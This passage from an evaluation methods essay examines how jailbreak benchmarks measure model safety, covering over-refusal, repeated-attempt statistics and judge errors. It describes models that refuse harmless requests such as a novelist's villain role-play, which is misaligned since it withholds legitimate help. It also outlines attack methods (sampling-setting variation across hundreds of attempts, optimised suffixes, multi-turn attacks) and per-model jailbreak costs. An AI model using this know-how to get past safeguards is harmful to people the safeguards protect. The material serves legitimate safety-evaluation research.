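Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". If it returns a blank page to every request, all its answers are acceptable with or without an attack, so its resilience gap is zero.

A system that gives a blank response to every request gets a perfect score on a jailbreak benchmark, with or without an attack, because even the plain requests are harmful. Reporting both rates therefore doesn't show that the system is useless. This makes the problem worse than with a constant classifier, which can be identified by its poor clean accuracy. The tester also needs to measure how often the system answers requests that it should answer.

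Real systems can show a similar tendency. A developer may train a model to refuse any prompt that has the form of a known jailbreak. Such a model would do better under attack than on plain requests, but it might also refuse a novelist who asks it to play a villain.

*FORTRESS* (2025) pairs every adversarial request with a harmless one on a related subject. For example, a request for a way to make a chemical weapon is paired with one for a way to make aspirin. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses shows how much of its safety comes from refusing too much.

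*FORTRESS* is also one of five tests behind the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the first. The exact weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model U refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model V refuses 90% and answers 97%. In an ordinary weighted average, V scores 93 and U scores 83 if refusals have 60% of the weight, but U scores 94 and V scores 91 if they have 90%. A model that refuses everything would score 60 and 90 under the same weights. Readers who want to compare models for a particular use therefore need the two shares as well as the index.

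A weak model may try to help with every request and fail at most of them, including the harmful ones. Its answers to the harmful ones then look acceptable because they are useless. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside capability scores.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. They start from the fact that a measured rate is an estimate. A jailbreak test measures success on a sample of requests to estimate the probability of success for a whole class of attacks, just as a drug trial measures survival among its participants to estimate survival among all patients who might take the drug.

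The threat model defines the probability that an attack succeeds. It has to specify what the attacker knows and may do, what counts as a success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and how common each kind is. The tester also has to state how to combine results from several attempts at the same request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Second, each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. This condition would fail if a trial recorded deaths more carefully in one group than in the other.

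The choice of requests can break the second condition. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and the models it tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were not harmful, such as a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Requests like these also distort a resilience gap. If the judge counts helpful answers to harmless requests as unsafe, the model looks less safe without an attack, and fewer answers are left for an attack to change from safe to unsafe.

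A higher attack success rate for one hazard than for another doesn't necessarily mean that the model is weaker there, because the benchmark's requests about the two hazards may differ in difficulty. For example, results from the 24 requests per hazard in the MLCommons benchmark can't establish that models guard against violent crime less well than against privacy violations.

### One attempt against many

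A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, is the clearest failure of the first condition that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The attack that scored 0.89 varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, it collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the answer most likely to be harmful. The other attack, which scored 0.31, added optimised text to the request and collected a single answer.

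If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With 392 attempts, this grows very quickly:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 392 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

With 392 attempts, a success chance of about 0.56% per attempt is enough to produce a score of 0.89. The published scores therefore don't show that the first attack was better. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the second attack 392 attempts, using different versions of its added text.

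The success rate after many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone, because it also depends on how successes are spread over the requests. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 20% of the time. The first always complies with one fifth of the requests and never with the rest, so after 49 attempts at each request the success rate is still 20%. The second has an independent 20% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, so after 49 attempts the rate is almost 100%.

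Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in an experiment with two Llama 2 models and 100 requests. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

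Repetition alone is therefore a strong attack. Llama 2 7B gave at least one unsafe answer to 83% of plain requests when each was sent 50 times with very random settings. In the earlier large comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The judges differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the more elaborate methods added.

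For a resilience gap, the plain requests must therefore get as many attempts as the rewritten ones. The MLCommons figure meets this requirement, since it compares the average result of one plain prompt with that of one rewritten prompt. A worst-case figure would not meet it if each request were tried once in plain form but counted as lost when any of the eleven attacks succeeded. A plain request that works 2% of the time would work at least once in eleven attempts 20% of the time, so the measured gap would be 18 points even if the attacks had no effect.

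A success rate for attacks on a language model is incomplete without the number of attempts allowed, just as one for an image classifier is incomplete without the perturbation budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures are low, but they don't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

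The formula for repeated attempts can also give wrong estimates, because real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's figures for public competitions, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The 4,508 participants averaged over 1,200 attempts each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 participants, or 26%, did. Many people probably tried only a few times, and much of the success must have come from a minority with better methods or easier targets.

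An attacker can also try repeatedly within a conversation, where each message can build on the last answer. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a 2026 report on 15 models, found that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with a single message and 73.35% over several. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was 34.74 points lower over several messages than with one. These differences compare two kinds of attack, so they aren't resilience gaps, but they show that a gap measured with single prompts, like MLCommons's, may not hold in conversations.

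*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, which avoids having to choose a number of attempts. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no attack that worked across requests was found for less than about $14,000. Like the distance to the nearest adversarial example, this cost measures how much effort a failure takes. Both estimates are upper bounds, because someone may find a cheaper attack or a closer example.

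### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss unsafe answers and can wrongly flag acceptable ones. If the true unsafe share is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = α × (share of unsafe answers caught) + (1 − α) × (share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe. Each gives unsafe answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. With 1,000 answers per system, they come about like this:

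| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 380 (76%) | 450 (90%) |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 80 (16%) | 150 (30%) |
| Judge's correct decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but its mistakes are mostly misses on A and mostly false alarms on B. A larger sample would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain.

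If the tester knows both of the judge's rates for each system, the error can be undone:

α = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers evaluate the judge separately for each system and each kind of attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. In one study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The same study found that an older model, Claude 2.1, had a way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for compliance.

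Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe system would then appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, and the measured rates were only 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% under attack. Correcting the 11.08% for these errors would give an impossible −59%. The judge must therefore wrongly flag a much smaller share of acceptable answers on most of the benchmark, probably because many answers are simple refusals, which are easy to classify. The human-labelled answers were responses to jailbreaks, which are harder to judge.

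This matters for the gap because an attack changes the kind of answer that the judge sees. The judge's errors can create a gap if its two rates change under attack, but can only shrink an existing gap if the rates stay the same. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are unsafe in both conditions and the judge always catches 84% of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers to plain requests and 12% under attack. The measured rates are then 9% and 16%, a gap of about 7 points for a system that the attack didn't affect. A judge that fails to decode an encoded answer will pass it as acceptable, which could produce a negative gap.

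Maple and colleagues hope to remove the part of the error that all systems share by grading each one against a reference system. They divide the system's unsafe rate by the reference's, and rate a ratio of 3 or more "poor" and 1.5 to 3 "fair". Division doesn't remove false alarms, though. If the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and another system 10%, the true ratio is 5. With a judge that catches 84% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, the measured rates are 11.5% and 17.4%, and the ratio is 1.5. The second system still measures as less safe than the reference, but its grade changes from "poor" to "fair".

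Disagreement among human labellers also limits how well the judge can be evaluated. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers. They agreed well on whether an answer was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but less well on the two scores behind that verdict, at 0.54 and 0.63. One person then labelled each of the other 819 answers. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to use a larger set of human labels and a new judge to investigate the negative gaps.
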